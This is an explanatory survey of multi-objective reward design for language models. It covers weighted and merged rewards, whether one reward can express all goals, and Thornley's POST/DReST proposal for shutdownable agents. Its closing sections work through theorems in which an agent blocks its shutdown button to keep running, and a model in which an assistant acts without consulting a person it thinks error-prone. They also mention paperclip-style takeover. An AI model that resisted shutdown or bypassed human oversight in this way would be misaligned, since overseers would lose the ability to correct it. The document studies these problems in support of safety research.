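3. Score the responses on every objective, and combine the scores using those weights.
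4. Update the model on the combined score.

Suppose a response has advantages of 3 for correctness and −1 for brevity. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, its total advantage is 2.2, so the update makes the response more likely when the model is given those weights. With weights of 0.2 and 0.8, the total is −0.2, so the update makes the response less likely given these weights.

Each gradient step still uses one number, and training as a whole also maximises one number, the average weighted score over all the weights developers might draw. Because the method uses weighted sums, no weights make B the best response when the options are A, B and C. Chen and colleagues note that developers can use Tchebycheff scalarisation in the third step instead.

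The weights on the objectives can enter the model in several ways. A hypernetwork is a second network that takes the weights as input and outputs every parameter of the model, which makes it too large for most language models. Adding the weights to the model's input takes almost no extra memory or computation, but Chen and colleagues warn that it limits how much the behaviour can vary. Rewards-in-Context (2024) puts target scores in the prompt and trains the model on examples labelled with the scores they achieved, so using it requires knowing the range of each reward.

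Panacea (2024) puts the user's weights on the objectives inside the network. It leaves the original parameters fixed and adds a small trainable adapter, the product of three matrices UΣV. Σ is diagonal, and some of its entries are these weights multiplied by a learned constant. Raising the weight on brevity therefore strengthens one learned component of every adapted layer.

### Which weights to practise on

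Developers must also decide how often to draw each weighting during training. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) compared three distributions. Drawing mostly balanced weights worked best when the objectives were harmlessness and helpfulness, but worst when they were humour and helpfulness. For the second pair, drawing mostly lopsided weights recovered much of the front.

The MAESTRO method adjusts the distribution of weights during training. It puts the weights in the prompt as an instruction, such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", and regularly shifts the distribution towards weights that give the model the lowest weighted score. MAESTRO matched or beat all three fixed distributions on both pairs.

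However, the model can score low on a weighting even when it needs no more training on it. In the running example, the best possible weighted score is 10 when all the weight is on one objective and only 5 when the weights are equal. The method would therefore favour equal weights even if the model already gave the best response to every weighting.

One test question asked which animals a person could hunt for fun. With all the weight on helpfulness, the model listed deer, ducks and other game. With equal weights, it also advised checking local laws and getting a licence, and with all the weight on harmlessness it refused to answer.

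### Merging separately trained models

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, moved the trade-off to after training. They fine-tuned one copy of a pre-trained model on each reward and averaged the copies parameter by parameter:

θ = λ₁θ₁ + λ₂θ₂ + … + λₘθₘ

The shares λ are zero or more and sum to one. Developers can set them equal to the user's weights, or try several values on test questions and keep the best. Two training runs are enough for any number of trade-offs between two rewards, and the merged model takes no more compute to run than either original.

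It is surprising that this works, because a network's behaviour is not a linear function of its parameters. Rame and colleagues state two working hypotheses. The first is that the merged model scores at least as high on every reward as the same average of the original models' scores. If the two originals score (10, 0) and (0, 10), an equal merge should score at least (5, 5), which is the expected score from choosing between them by coin toss. The second is that the merged models are Pareto optimal among the models that the same training procedure could produce.

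The one-parameter losses from the last section, (θ − 1)² and (θ + 1)², are an ideal case for merging. Training on each loss separately gives θ = 1 and θ = −1. Merging these with shares λ and 1 − λ gives θ = 2λ − 1, the same result as training on the weighted sum with those weights. If we multiply the first loss by 4, training with equal weights gives θ = 0.6, but an equal merge still gives 0. Both points are Pareto optimal, but merging with given shares no longer gives the same result as training with those shares as weights.

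Rame and colleagues prove that their hypotheses approximately hold for quadratic rewards whose curvatures align, which is a reasonable approximation when the models stay close together. Starting from the same pre-trained model helps keep them close. Merging fails for networks trained from scratch, because two networks can perform similar computations with their hidden units in different positions, so averaging mixes unrelated parameters. Attempts to align the units before averaging have had only moderate success.

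The summarisation experiments used LLaMA-7B, with one reward for completeness and one for factual accuracy. The score is the area that each Pareto front left uncovered, so lower is better. Merging two models scored 0.367 on news articles, compared with 0.340 for separate runs at many weightings. On Reddit posts it scored 1.176, compared with 1.186. Merging therefore came close to separate runs, which need more compute, without consistently beating them. When the task was training a simulated humanoid to walk, a single run with equally weighted rewards did slightly better than any merge.

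Later variants change how the models are trained or how they are combined. Bone Soups (2025) trains each model on a weighted mixture of rewards, with weights such as 0.7 and 0.3, instead of on a single reward. Multi-objective decoding (2024) averages the models' predictions for each token, but it has to run every model for every token.

### Comparing the methods

Lee and colleagues compared these approaches on LLaMA-2-7B, an older model, with rewards for harmlessness and helpfulness. They tested 11 weightings of the two rewards and averaged the results over five seeds. The lowest score in the table is each method's weighted reward at the weighting where it performed worst.

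| Method | Hypervolume | Lowest weighted score | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | 8.79 | 0.29 | 18.5 |
| Bone Soups | 9.48 | 0.41 | at least 18.8 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 6.60 | 0.02 | 20.1 |
| Panacea | 7.72 | 0.32 | 20.4 |
| MAESTRO | 10.59 | 0.76 | 9.0 |

Training a separate model for each of the 11 weightings took 102 GPU hours, so MAESTRO used about as much compute as one of those runs. When Lee and colleagues scored the same responses with reward models that no method had trained on, MAESTRO stayed ahead and Rewards-in-Context did much worse. On summaries, however, MAESTRO and Bone Soups had almost the same hypervolume (1.48 and 1.47), and Bone Soups had the better lowest score. Lee and colleagues had to rebuild Panacea and left out one step of Bone Soups, so the original versions might do better.

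*Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters* (Karouzos and Aletras, 2026) combines merging with training on random weights. Its method, LambdaMix, gives each objective its own adapter and mixes the adapters in proportion to the weights. The mixed model generates the responses, and the same weights combine the rewards, so the adapters learn together instead of being trained separately and merged afterwards.

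With Qwen3.5-9B on harmlessness and helpfulness, LambdaMix had a hypervolume of 0.87, compared with 0.78 for a model that read the weights in its prompt. These values are on a different scale from those in the previous table. The two methods differed more in how much the weights changed behaviour. Average helpfulness varied by 1.93 points across the 11 weightings with LambdaMix and by 0.30 with the prompt. Both methods trained on 32,000 responses, while merging used 64,000 and a set of five separate models used 160,000.

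On Olmo 3 7B, a method that switches between separately trained adapters had a higher hypervolume than LambdaMix. Normalising each reward separately, as GDPO does, raised LambdaMix's hypervolume on all four models for harmlessness and helpfulness. It did so on two of four models for mathematics, and on neither of the two models tested on rewriting comments.

It is unclear whether the weights are better placed in prompts or in adapters. Prompts outperformed Panacea's adapters in the first comparison, but LambdaMix's adapters outperformed prompts in the second. Each paper tested its own method against its own versions of the others, and neither tested MAESTRO against LambdaMix.

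### Weights that the model never practised

Randomly drawn training weights almost never include the exact weights a user will choose, so every model of this kind has to generalise. To test how much this depends on training with varied mixtures and weights, Karouzos and Aletras trained versions of LambdaMix with the adapter mixture, the reward weights or both fixed at 0.5 and 0.5. They then tested every version at the same 11 mixtures.

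| What varied in training | Hypervolume | Range of helpfulness | Range of harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture and reward weights | 0.87 | 1.93 | 1.98 |
| Mixture only | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Reward weights only | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Neither | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.17 |

A model trained only on the equal mixture barely responded to other mixtures. The last row also shows that hypervolume can be misleading. A model trained for a single trade-off scored higher than the prompted model, because one good compromise can dominate a large area.

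Even in a well-trained model, responses reflect the weights only on average. LambdaMix's responses to a question about manipulative marketing scored 10.6, 5.8 and 7.8 for harmlessness at helpfulness weights of 0, 0.5 and 1. The response with no weight on harmlessness scored as less harmful than the one with equal weights.

### Someone still has to choose

Postponing the trade-off has advantages. A developer can show people what each setting does before anyone commits to one, different users can have different settings, and nobody has to retrain the model when priorities change. But someone still has to choose the objectives' weights, and the agent then follows an ordinary weighted sum.

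A single user can pick a setting by trying a few, but a group needs a procedure for choosing one. Vamplew and colleagues suggest consultation or a vote, but note that this takes time and has the known problems of voting systems. A formula agreed in advance avoids the vote, though it may just reflect average preferences and neglect minorities.

Large groups also pose a technical problem if each person's interests count as a separate objective. Vamplew and colleagues report that most existing algorithms are efficient for only two to four objectives, and Karouzos and Aletras tested only two at a time. But Chen and colleagues describe a method that combines low-rank adapters and handles up to 40 objectives.

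Adjustable weights also let a user turn down an objective that the developers wanted to protect. Karouzos and Aletras warn that lowering the weight on harmlessness may produce more harmful responses, and advise developers to test the available settings and restrict them where necessary. The developers therefore have to decide before release how far users can move each weight.

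## Can one reward express everything people want from an AI agent?

Even when users can adjust the weights, an agent maximises one weighted sum at a time. Some researchers think one sum is enough, because a well-chosen reward can represent any goal. In his reward hypothesis, Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, proposed that having a goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number the agent receives over time. According to *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, a forum post that argues against this view, Sutton said in 2015 that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem".

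Whether one reward can express every goal is a separate question from whether training on it can produce a capable agent, or is a safe way to build one.

### One reward and general intelligence

In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Singh and colleagues, including Sutton, made a claim about capability. They proposed that intelligence and all its associated abilities can arise from maximising one reward in a rich enough environment. For example, a squirrel that only wants to avoid hunger still has to recognise nuts, remember where it buried them and keep other squirrels from stealing them.

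The best evidence from proponents of a single reward is AlphaZero, a program that learned to play Go from a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Earlier researchers had treated openings, tactics and endgames as separate problems with separate objectives, and had found it hard to combine the results. AlphaZero learned all these skills together because each helps it win. Go is a favourable case, though, since a game has one agreed measure of success.

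Silver and colleagues also think a single reward can represent many kinds of goal, including weighted combinations of objectives and risk aversion. But they distinguish this from their main hypothesis, which is about the abilities an agent develops while pursuing any one reward.

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, replied that a single reward is a special case of multiple rewards, so methods that handle any number of rewards also handle one, but those built for one may not handle several. Maximising a weighted sum also misses policies in concave parts of the Pareto front, and an agent that receives only the total cannot prepare for a change in the weights.

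Vamplew and colleagues add that animals have separate drives for food, water, company and the avoidance of pain. An animal needs to respond to pain immediately, but it can go hungry for hours or days. Evolution selected only for reproductive success, yet it produced animals with many drives. This suggests that a capable agent needs several internal objectives, but also that one outer measure can produce them. Vamplew and colleagues accept that an agent trained on one reward might develop its own internal rewards, but they think it is more practical for developers to design the separate objectives themselves.

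### Capability and safety

Silver and colleagues suggest that even rewarding an agent with +1 for each round pebble it collects could lead to general intelligence. To collect more pebbles, the agent might learn about tides, invent tools, persuade people to help and found a company. Vamplew and colleagues point out that this closely resembles a well-known AI safety warning, in which a superintelligent system told to make paperclips enslaves humanity and uses up every available resource. Both papers could be right about the pebble collector, because an agent can be highly capable and still pursue a goal that harms people.

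The pebble example is a weaker argument for vector rewards than it first appears, because the danger comes from what the reward leaves out. Developers could add a penalty for harming people to the pebble reward and still keep a single total. An agent with two separate rewards would be just as dangerous if neither covered harm to people.

Vamplew and colleagues make a better case when they discuss oversight. Like Byrnes, they want overseers to see which objectives drove a decision and to change the trade-off without retraining. They add that the agent could report what would have happened under another trade-off, or hand the decision to a person when it recognises that a trade-off is new to it. They acknowledge that a superintelligent agent might deceive its overseers anyway, so they claim only that separate objectives make oversight easier.

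### When one reward is enough

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out the exact conditions under which the hypothesis is true. They treat a goal as a preference between lotteries over histories, where a history is the full sequence of an agent's observations and actions. One reward can express the goal if and only if the preference meets five conditions. The first three, completeness, transitivity and independence, have the same meaning as before. The other two are:

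- **Continuity.** If Y ranks between X and Z, some mixture of X and Z is exactly as good as Y.
- **Temporal γ-indifference.** Putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ, from 0 to 1, that depends only on that step.

The first four conditions are von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, which guarantee a utility for each whole history. Developers can turn this utility into a reward by setting each step's reward equal to the change in utility after that step. That reward may depend on everything that has happened so far, but the fifth condition makes it depend only on the current step.

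The fifth condition compares strengths of preference, which Bowling and colleagues do with coin tosses instead of numbers. Someone prefers W to X exactly as strongly as Y to Z if a coin toss between W and Z is as good to them as a coin toss between X and Y. If u is their utility function, the first toss has expected utility ½u(W) + ½u(Z) and the second ½u(X) + ½u(Y). These are equal exactly when u(W) − u(X) = u(Y) − u(Z).

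With all five conditions, the utility of a history that starts with step t and continues with h is

u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h).

The factor γ(t) may vary from step to step. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) shows that a sum of rewards without this factor requires a stronger additivity condition.

### What completeness and continuity exclude

An assistant that ranks policies only by Pareto dominance has preferences that violate completeness, because it leaves A = (10, 0) and B = (4, 4) unranked.

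Continuity rules out strict priorities because it requires that, whenever A ranks above B and B above C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. If correctness has strict priority over brevity, and scores are written as (correctness, brevity), then A = (10, 0) ranks above B, which scores 4 on correctness and less than 6 on brevity, and B ranks above C = (0, 10). An assistant that follows A with probability p and C otherwise has average returns of (10p, 10 − 10p). If p is below 0.4, this mixture is less correct than B and ranks below it. If p is 0.4, the mixture scores (4, 6), so it ties with B on correctness and ranks above it on brevity. If p is above 0.4, the mixture is more correct than B and ranks above it. No value of p makes the two equally good, so no single reward can express this priority over all lotteries.

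*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) therefore warns that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis gives up both incomparable options and incommensurable values. Completeness rules out incomparable options, and continuity rules out giving one value absolute priority over another, even when the agent can rank every pair of options.

Limits can violate both independence and continuity. Suppose the assistant should be as brief as possible while keeping its average correctness at 4 or above. B meets the limit and C does not, so B is better. If we mix each of them equally with A, B's mixture scores (7, 2) for correctness and brevity, and C's scores (5, 5). Both mixtures meet the limit and C's is briefer, so the preference reverses, which violates independence.

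Continuity fails as well. B ranks above A because it is briefer, and A ranks above C because C breaks the limit. But any mixture of B and C also breaks the limit, so it ranks below A however small the share of C. Bowling and colleagues give similar examples. Using a Lagrange multiplier is consistent with these examples, since it changes the reward during training instead of finding one reward that expresses the limit.

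### A goal that needs memory

Developers usually want a Markov reward, which depends only on the current state and action. Bowling and colleagues discuss a type of goal, first described by David Abel and others in 2021, that no Markov reward can express.

Suppose an assistant writes two drafts of an email. The developers want one formal draft and one casual draft, in either order. The state records only whether the assistant is writing the first or second draft.

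1. Formal then casual must beat formal then formal. The first drafts are the same, so a casual second draft must earn more than a formal one.
2. Casual then formal must beat casual then casual. The first drafts are again the same, so a formal second draft must earn more than a casual one.

These requirements contradict each other, so no such reward exists. The problem disappears if the state also records the style of the first draft, because the reward can then be higher for a second draft in the other style.

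Two separate rewards would also work. One could count formal drafts and the other casual drafts, with a target of at least 1 for each. Vector rewards can express strictly more goals than single rewards, but *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports a proof that they cannot express every goal either.

Memory also explains a disagreement about risk. Silver and colleagues say a single reward can represent risk aversion, while Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove that a Markov reward cannot. Bowling and colleagues give an example that helps to reconcile them. An agent receives 0 or 1 by chance, then chooses to receive another 0 or 1. If the developers penalise variation in the total heavily enough, the agent should choose the opposite of what it received, so that the total is always 1. A reward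 can produce this behaviour if it depends on the first payment, but not otherwise.

Adding memory to the state can repair a failure of the fifth condition, but it doesn't help with the first four. For example, an assistant that cannot rank A and B will not learn to rank them by remembering more about its past.

### Only weighted sums

In a weaker sense, one reward can express almost anything. If developers already know what the agent should do in every state, they can give it a reward of +1 for doing that and −1 for anything else. Skalse and Abate confirm that any policy that always takes the same action in the same state is optimal under some reward.

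Skalse and Abate consider this too weak to be useful, because training rarely finds the best policy in a complex task. The reward also has to rank imperfect policies correctly, since developers will end up with one of them. They therefore ask when a single Markov reward can rank every policy in the same order as a goal defined on the average returns of several rewards. They prove that this is possible only if a weighted sum of the original rewards also gives that order.

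The running example shows why. Suppose the goal is to make the lower of the two average returns as high as possible.

1. A and C each have a lower return of 0, so the goal ranks them equally. A single reward that expresses the goal must give them the same average, v.
2. A coin toss between them for each question then also averages v.
3. But the coin toss has average returns of (5, 5), so its lower return is 5, and the goal ranks it above A and C.

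No single reward can meet all three requirements. Skalse and Abate reach the same conclusion for strict priorities, limits, and goals that count how many targets a policy meets. The exceptions are degenerate cases. For example, if correctness is always the lower return, maximising the lower return means maximising correctness.

This theorem is about the utility of average returns. Developers can still use a single reward to maximise the average utility of individual answers, as OpenAI did when it multiplied safety by helpfulness.

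Skalse and Abate also assume that the goal ranks every pair of policies, so their negative results do not depend on incomplete preferences. Incomplete preferences are a further reason why a single reward may be inadequate.

They also identify goals they call modal, which a Markov reward usually can't express. An example is that a robot should always be able to return to its starting point. Two robots might follow the same path and earn the same rewards, even though only one could have turned back.

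### How a reward model scores forced choices

Developers often do not write the reward themselves, but fit a reward model to people's choices between pairs of responses. The usual formula is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each response x a score s(x) and assumes that

probability of choosing x over y = 1 / (1 + exp(s(y) − s(x))).

If the scores are equal, the probability is 50 per cent. A gap of 1 gives 73 per cent and a gap of 3 gives 95 per cent. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If raters choose x over y 70 per cent of the time and there are no other comparisons, the fitted gap is about 0.85.

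A rater who finds A and B incomparable but has to pick one may choose each about half the time. The fitted scores are then equal, as they would be if the rater found A and B equally good.

More comparisons make the problem worse. Suppose the rater also compares A+ = (10, 1) with A and B. The rater always chooses A+ over A but still finds A+ incomparable to B. The table shows the best-fitting Bradley–Terry probabilities if the rater sees each pair equally often.

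| Choice | Recorded (%) | Fitted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A+ over A | 100 | 82 |
| A+ over B | 50 | 68 |
| B over A | 50 | 68 |

The model puts B midway between A+ and A, although the rater never expressed a preference for A+ over B or for B over A. An agent trained on these scores would favour B over A. The model also understates the one preference the rater was sure about. More data of the same kind would not correct either error, because no set of three scores can reproduce all the recorded percentages.

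### When incomparability looks like error

Benavoli and colleagues model how a person might make such forced choices. The person has two utility functions and combines them with a weight w, but the weight varies from one choice to the next around an average t. They show that the probability of choosing x over y is then approximately

Φ( [t d₁ + (1 − t) d₂] / (τ |d₁ − d₂|) ).

Here d₁ and d₂ are x's leads over y on the two utilities, τ measures how much the weight varies, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a score into a probability much as the Bradley–Terry formula does. The numerator is x's lead at the average weight. The denominator acts as noise and is largest when the utilities disagree.

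Suppose the average weight on correctness is 0.4 and τ is 0.1. A+ then leads both A and B by 0.6 at the average weight. The person chooses A+ over A almost every time, because the two differ only in brevity. But A+ leads B by 6 on correctness and trails by 3 on brevity, so the noise is nine times as large and the person chooses A+ over B only about 75 per cent of the time. A Bradley–Terry model uses the same amount of noise for every pair, so fitting it to these choices gives A+ a smaller lead over B than over A.

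This matters for safety because a system that expects people to make mistakes has less reason to consult them. Benavoli and colleagues study a game in which an AI assistant can carry out a proposal, do nothing or let a person decide. Suppose the assistant is certain that the proposal is worth 6 to the person and that doing nothing is worth 4. If the person picks the better option 80 per cent of the time, letting them decide is worth 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 4 = 5.6 on average, so the assistant does better by carrying out the proposal without asking.

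Forcing a consistent person to choose between options they find incomparable can make them look unreliable, and an overconfident assistant will then avoid their supervision. Benavoli and colleagues prove that this effect disappears if people can report that two options are incomparable, provided they make no real mistakes. If they do make mistakes, the assistant still has no reason to defer unless it is also uncertain about what they want.

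A set of 1,000 simulations, each with 30 noisy preferences, tested whether an assistant needs to track its uncertainty about a person's utility. An assistant that kept only its single best estimate never deferred to the person, while assistants that tracked their uncertainty sometimes did. In a separate example, a simulated person could keep both options instead of choosing one. From 100 such choices, the learning method recovered two hidden utility functions, apart from differences that would not affect the choices.

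These results concern small mathematical models, not language models. They assume that the assistant maximises the person's expected utility and reasons by Bayesian updating. A person might answer "cannot compare" because their values conflict, but Benavoli and colleagues note that people may also give this answer when two options are too similar to tell apart.

### Giving shutdown instructions priority

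Benavoli and colleagues also argue that some instructions need strict priority over an agent's other goals. They consider an agent that should shut down when told to, stay on otherwise, and do useful work while it is on. If the agent's preferences about shutdown and its preferences about the work do not depend on each other, its utility is the sum of one term for following the shutdown instruction and one for the work.

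The bonus for following the instruction has to exceed anything the agent could gain from its tasks by ignoring the instruction. If each task is worth up to 5 points, a bonus of 12 is enough for two tasks but not for three. An infinite bonus would always be enough, but every obedient plan would have the same infinite value, whether the agent did its work well or badly.

A lexicographic order that puts the instruction first avoids both problems. It gives up continuity but keeps completeness, because it still ranks every pair of plans. A large finite bonus would have the same effect if developers could put a limit on the total value of the tasks.

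The proposal works best when the agent knows for certain whether a plan follows the instruction. If plans only change the probability of following it, an agent that gives the instruction strict priority must give up any amount of useful work for the slightest increase in that probability. Benavoli and colleagues describe a similar problem with a rule against killing. Driving always carries some risk of a fatal accident, so a robot that gave this rule strict priority might refuse to drive.

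They think a shutdown instruction is easier to handle because its meaning is fairly clear, provided the system can stop safely, as when a pilot takes over from an autopilot. They also assume in their model that people make mistakes about tasks but not about shutdown. They leave open how to build such a priority into a real system.

### Pooling many people's choices

Reward models usually combine choices from many people. An even split between two responses could come from raters who find them equally good, from raters who cannot compare them, or from two groups with strong, opposite preferences. The Bradley–Terry model gives the two responses equal scores in all three cases.

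Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, showed that pooling choices in this way amounts to a voting rule called the Borda count, which ranks each option by how often it beats the others. This happens because, at the best fit, each response's predicted number of wins equals its recorded number, so a response with more wins gets a higher score if raters see every pair equally often.

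The result can go against the majority. Suppose 100 people judge three responses to a medical question: a full answer, an answer with warnings and a refusal. Fifty-five people rank them in that order. The other 45 put the answer with warnings first, the refusal second and the full answer last.

The full answer beats each of the others by 55 to 45, so its average win rate is 55 per cent. The answer with warnings gets 45 per cent of the votes against the full answer and 100 per cent against the refusal, an average of 72.5 per cent. The reward model therefore scores it highest, although most people prefer the full answer to it. If the developers had left out the refusal, the full answer would have come first.

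Forced choices also leave out how much each person cares. Skalse and Abate compare their theorem to a 1955 result by the economist John Harsanyi. He showed that if a group has a utility function and treats two lotteries as equal whenever every member's expected utility is the same under both, the group's utility function must be a weighted combination of the members' utilities. Computing that combination requires knowing how much each person gains or loses. If 60 people gain 1 point from one response and 40 people gain 10 points from another, the totals are 60 and 400, but a reward model fitted to their choices gives the first response the higher reward.

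### Acting when the objectives do not decide

In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2018), Peter Eckersley argued that systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives should not have an objective that ranks every outcome. He drew on theorems in ethics that show no complete ranking of possible populations can respect certain strong moral intuitions all at once. He explored using a partial order or a probability distribution over several complete rankings instead.

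Suppose we have three convictions that form a cycle: X is better than Y, Y is better than Z, and Z is better than X. Any complete ranking has to reject at least one of them, and a single ranking hides the conflict. A partial order can leave the disputed pairs unranked. A probability distribution over rankings makes the conflict visible. The probabilities of rejecting each conviction must add up to at least 1, so the agent has to reject at least one of them with a probability of at least a third.

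The main objection is that an agent has to act even when its objectives do not determine what it should do. Waiting is also an action, and may be a bad one. In Benavoli and colleagues' model, the assistant takes no action if it cannot rank its options, which in practice favours leaving things as they are.

An agent that can't rank all its options could choose in two stages. Benavoli and colleagues cite research suggesting that people often do this, first discarding the options that are clearly worse and then using a secondary rule, sometimes a partly random one, to choose among the rest. The secondary rule produces a decision without implying that the chosen option was better. The agent could instead ask someone when it can't rank the options.

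Asking takes time, however. Vamplew and colleagues imagine a parrot escaping in an automated factory whose control system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against damaged products. If there is time, the system can call a person, or shut down safely if nobody answers. If the parrot flies straight at the production line, the system has to act at once and let people review the decision later. Its designers need to choose a fallback in advance, and any fallback favours some objectives over others. A system that always stops the line, for example, puts the parrot's safety ahead of production.

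## Can an agent be trained to have incomplete preferences?

An agent whose preferences leave its options unranked can choose between them at random. The philosopher Elliott Thornley builds a safety proposal on this idea in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025). The proposal is to train agents to rank outcomes that last equally long, but to have no preference between running for a short time and running for a long time. Such an agent would have no reason to stop people from shutting it down. Thornley and several co-authors have tried the method on small coin-collecting agents and on language models.

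### Why complete preferences make shutdown harder

Thornley (2024) presents theorems about an agent with a shutdown button. The agent can leave the button alone or act to make people more or less likely to press it. According to one theorem, as restated in Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), the agent will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects to happen without one, and will reliably try to cause a press if it prefers what it expects to follow one.

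Suppose the agent values the rest of its run at 10 if it keeps working and at 4 if it shuts down. There is a 50 per cent chance that people will press the shutdown button, so leaving the button alone is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7. If blocking the button cuts the chance of a press to 10 per cent, blocking is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4, so the agent blocks the button.

The theorem rests on six assumptions. Five, including transitivity and planning by working backwards from later choices, are familiar from decision theory. The sixth is that the agent does not care whether it has tampered with the button, only what happens afterwards.

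An agent that valued running and shutting down equally would have no reason to touch the shutdown button. But if its preferences are complete, any improvement to one outcome breaks the tie, just as A+ beat B when the weights made A and B equal. A useful agent has to respond to small improvements in its work, so it will often prefer one outcome to the other. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) try to avoid such a preference by giving up complete preferences.

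### Preferences only between trajectories of the same length

A trajectory is the sequence of situations and actions that an agent goes through before shutdown, and its length is the number of timesteps this takes. Thornley's condition, Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), has two parts:

- The agent has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length.
- The agent has no preference between any two trajectories of different lengths.

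Suppose an agent can collect 1 or 2 coins in a short run and 1 or 4 in a long run. Under POST, it prefers 2 coins to 1 in a short run and 4 coins to 1 in a long run, but has no preference between any short run and any long one. These preferences are incomplete. If the agent found 2 coins in a short run exactly as good as both long runs, it would have to find the two long runs equally good, but it prefers the long run with 4 coins.

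POST produces a partial order with a separate ranking for each run length. Under Pareto dominance, raising A's brevity from 0 to 4 was enough to make it dominate B, but no number of coins makes a POST agent prefer a long run to a short one.

Thornley and colleagues define preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X, and lacks a preference if it sometimes chooses X and sometimes Y. This definition suits a trainer, who can observe only choices, but it does not distinguish options the agent finds incomparable from options it values equally.

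POST is meant as a safeguard in case training gives an agent the wrong goals. Thornley argues that even an agent that cared only about making paperclips would allow shutdown if it satisfied POST and a few other conditions. Unlike an agent that gives shutdown instructions strict priority, a POST agent doesn't need a goal about shutdown. Developers can also measure the length of a run exactly, so they can reward behaviour that satisfies POST more reliably than they can reward honesty or helpfulness.

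### From certain outcomes to gambles

Thornley and colleagues argue that an agent can pick at random between short and long runs without resisting shutdown half the time. Outside training, they say, its actions rarely settle how long a run will last and only change the probability of each length. A competent agent also never gives any length a probability of exactly zero, because no later evidence could then change its mind. Resisting and allowing shutdown are therefore two lotteries over the same possible lengths.

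The next step also assumes that an agent with no preference between some outcomes will not give anything up to change their probabilities. Thornley and colleagues illustrate this with a shop that picks your ice cream by spinning a wheel. If you have no preference between the flavours on the wheel, you will not pay the seller to make one of them more likely.

With some other conditions, this leads to a rule called Neutrality. Given two lotteries X and Y over the same lengths, the agent always chooses X over Y if X is at least as good for every length and better for at least one. This is Pareto dominance again, with a score for each possible length instead of each objective.

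Neutrality leaves many lotteries unranked, so Thornley derives a stronger rule, Neutrality+. Let u(X | l) be the expected utility of lottery X if the run turns out to have length l. The agent chooses X over Y whenever

Σ u(X | l) > Σ u(Y | l),

where both sums run over all the possible lengths. An ordinary expected-utility maximiser would multiply each term by the probability of that length. Neutrality+ leaves the probabilities out.

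One test question for language models shows the difference. A model is drafting a speech and may be shut down early or late. It can spend time making a late shutdown more likely, but its draft will then be slightly worse whenever the shutdown happens.

| Option | Early shutdown | Late shutdown | Expected score | Neutrality+ sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the odds alone | 60% chance, score 4 | 40% chance, score 9 | 6.0 | 13 |
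| Pay to change the odds | 30% chance, score 3 | 70% chance, score 8 | 6.5 | 11 |

A model that maximises its expected score pays, while one that follows Neutrality+ does not. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) compares the Neutrality+ model to a person who is certain that nothing they do can affect their chance of dying at each moment.

Neutrality+ is a form of linear scalarisation, so it needs exchange rates between scores for different lengths. Developers would set these rates by training the agent to be indifferent between particular gambles. The rule also ranks every pair of lotteries over the same lengths. Thornley notes that if the agent chooses only between such lotteries after training, its preferences over the options it faces are complete. The incomplete preferences matter during training, because they keep the probability of shutdown out of the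 number that the agent later maximises.

### The DReST reward

To train for POST, Thornley and colleagues use a reward called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST). The agent repeats the same task in a series of short episodes. It cannot tell which episode it is in or remember what it chose before. In episode i, a coin worth c earns

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

Here λ is a constant between 0 and 1, a is how many times the agent has already chosen a run of this length in the series, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the highest total value of coins the agent could collect in a run of this length.

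The fraction c/m rewards the agent for doing well, whatever length it chooses. The multiplier in front falls each time the agent repeats a length. If the agent has chosen all the lengths equally often, a equals (i − 1)/k and the multiplier is 1.

Suppose the agent can choose a short run with up to 2 coins or a long run with up to 4, and λ is 0.9. The table shows the multipliers if its first three runs are long, long and short.

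| Episode | Earlier runs | Multiplier for a long run | Multiplier for a short run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | long | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| 3 | long, long | 0.90 | 1.11 |
| 4 | long, long, short | 0.95 | 1.05 |

In episode 3, a long run with all 4 coins earns 0.90 and a short run with both coins earns 1.11. A short run with only 1 coin earns half as much, about 0.56. The agent therefore does best by varying the length of its runs and collecting every coin it can.

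An agent that could count episodes would simply alternate. Since this one cannot, all it can do is choose a long run with some fixed probability p. Over two episodes, the chance of two different lengths is 2p(1 − p). If the agent always collects every coin, its average total reward is

1.949 + 0.105 × 2p(1 − p).

Expected reward is highest at p = 0.5, where it is about 2.001. Always choosing the same length earns 1.949. More generally, Thornley and colleagues prove that in any series of more than one episode, every policy with the highest expected reward chooses all the lengths equally often and collects as much as possible within each.

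### A single reward can produce random choice

DReST gives each episode a single number as its reward, which an ordinary policy-gradient method can train on. Adding up these rewards gives a complete ranking of all possible series of episodes. Yet the policy that does best under this ranking chooses randomly between short and long runs, no matter how many more coins the long run offers.

This works because the DReST multiplier depends on earlier choices that the agent can't see. If an agent can observe everything that affects its reward, some deterministic policy is always optimal. Under DReST, every optimal policy has to be stochastic. A scalar training signal therefore does not by itself give the trained agent complete preferences. The reward ranks whole series of episodes, while the agent's preferences show in its choices within a single episode.

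### Tests on coin-collecting agents

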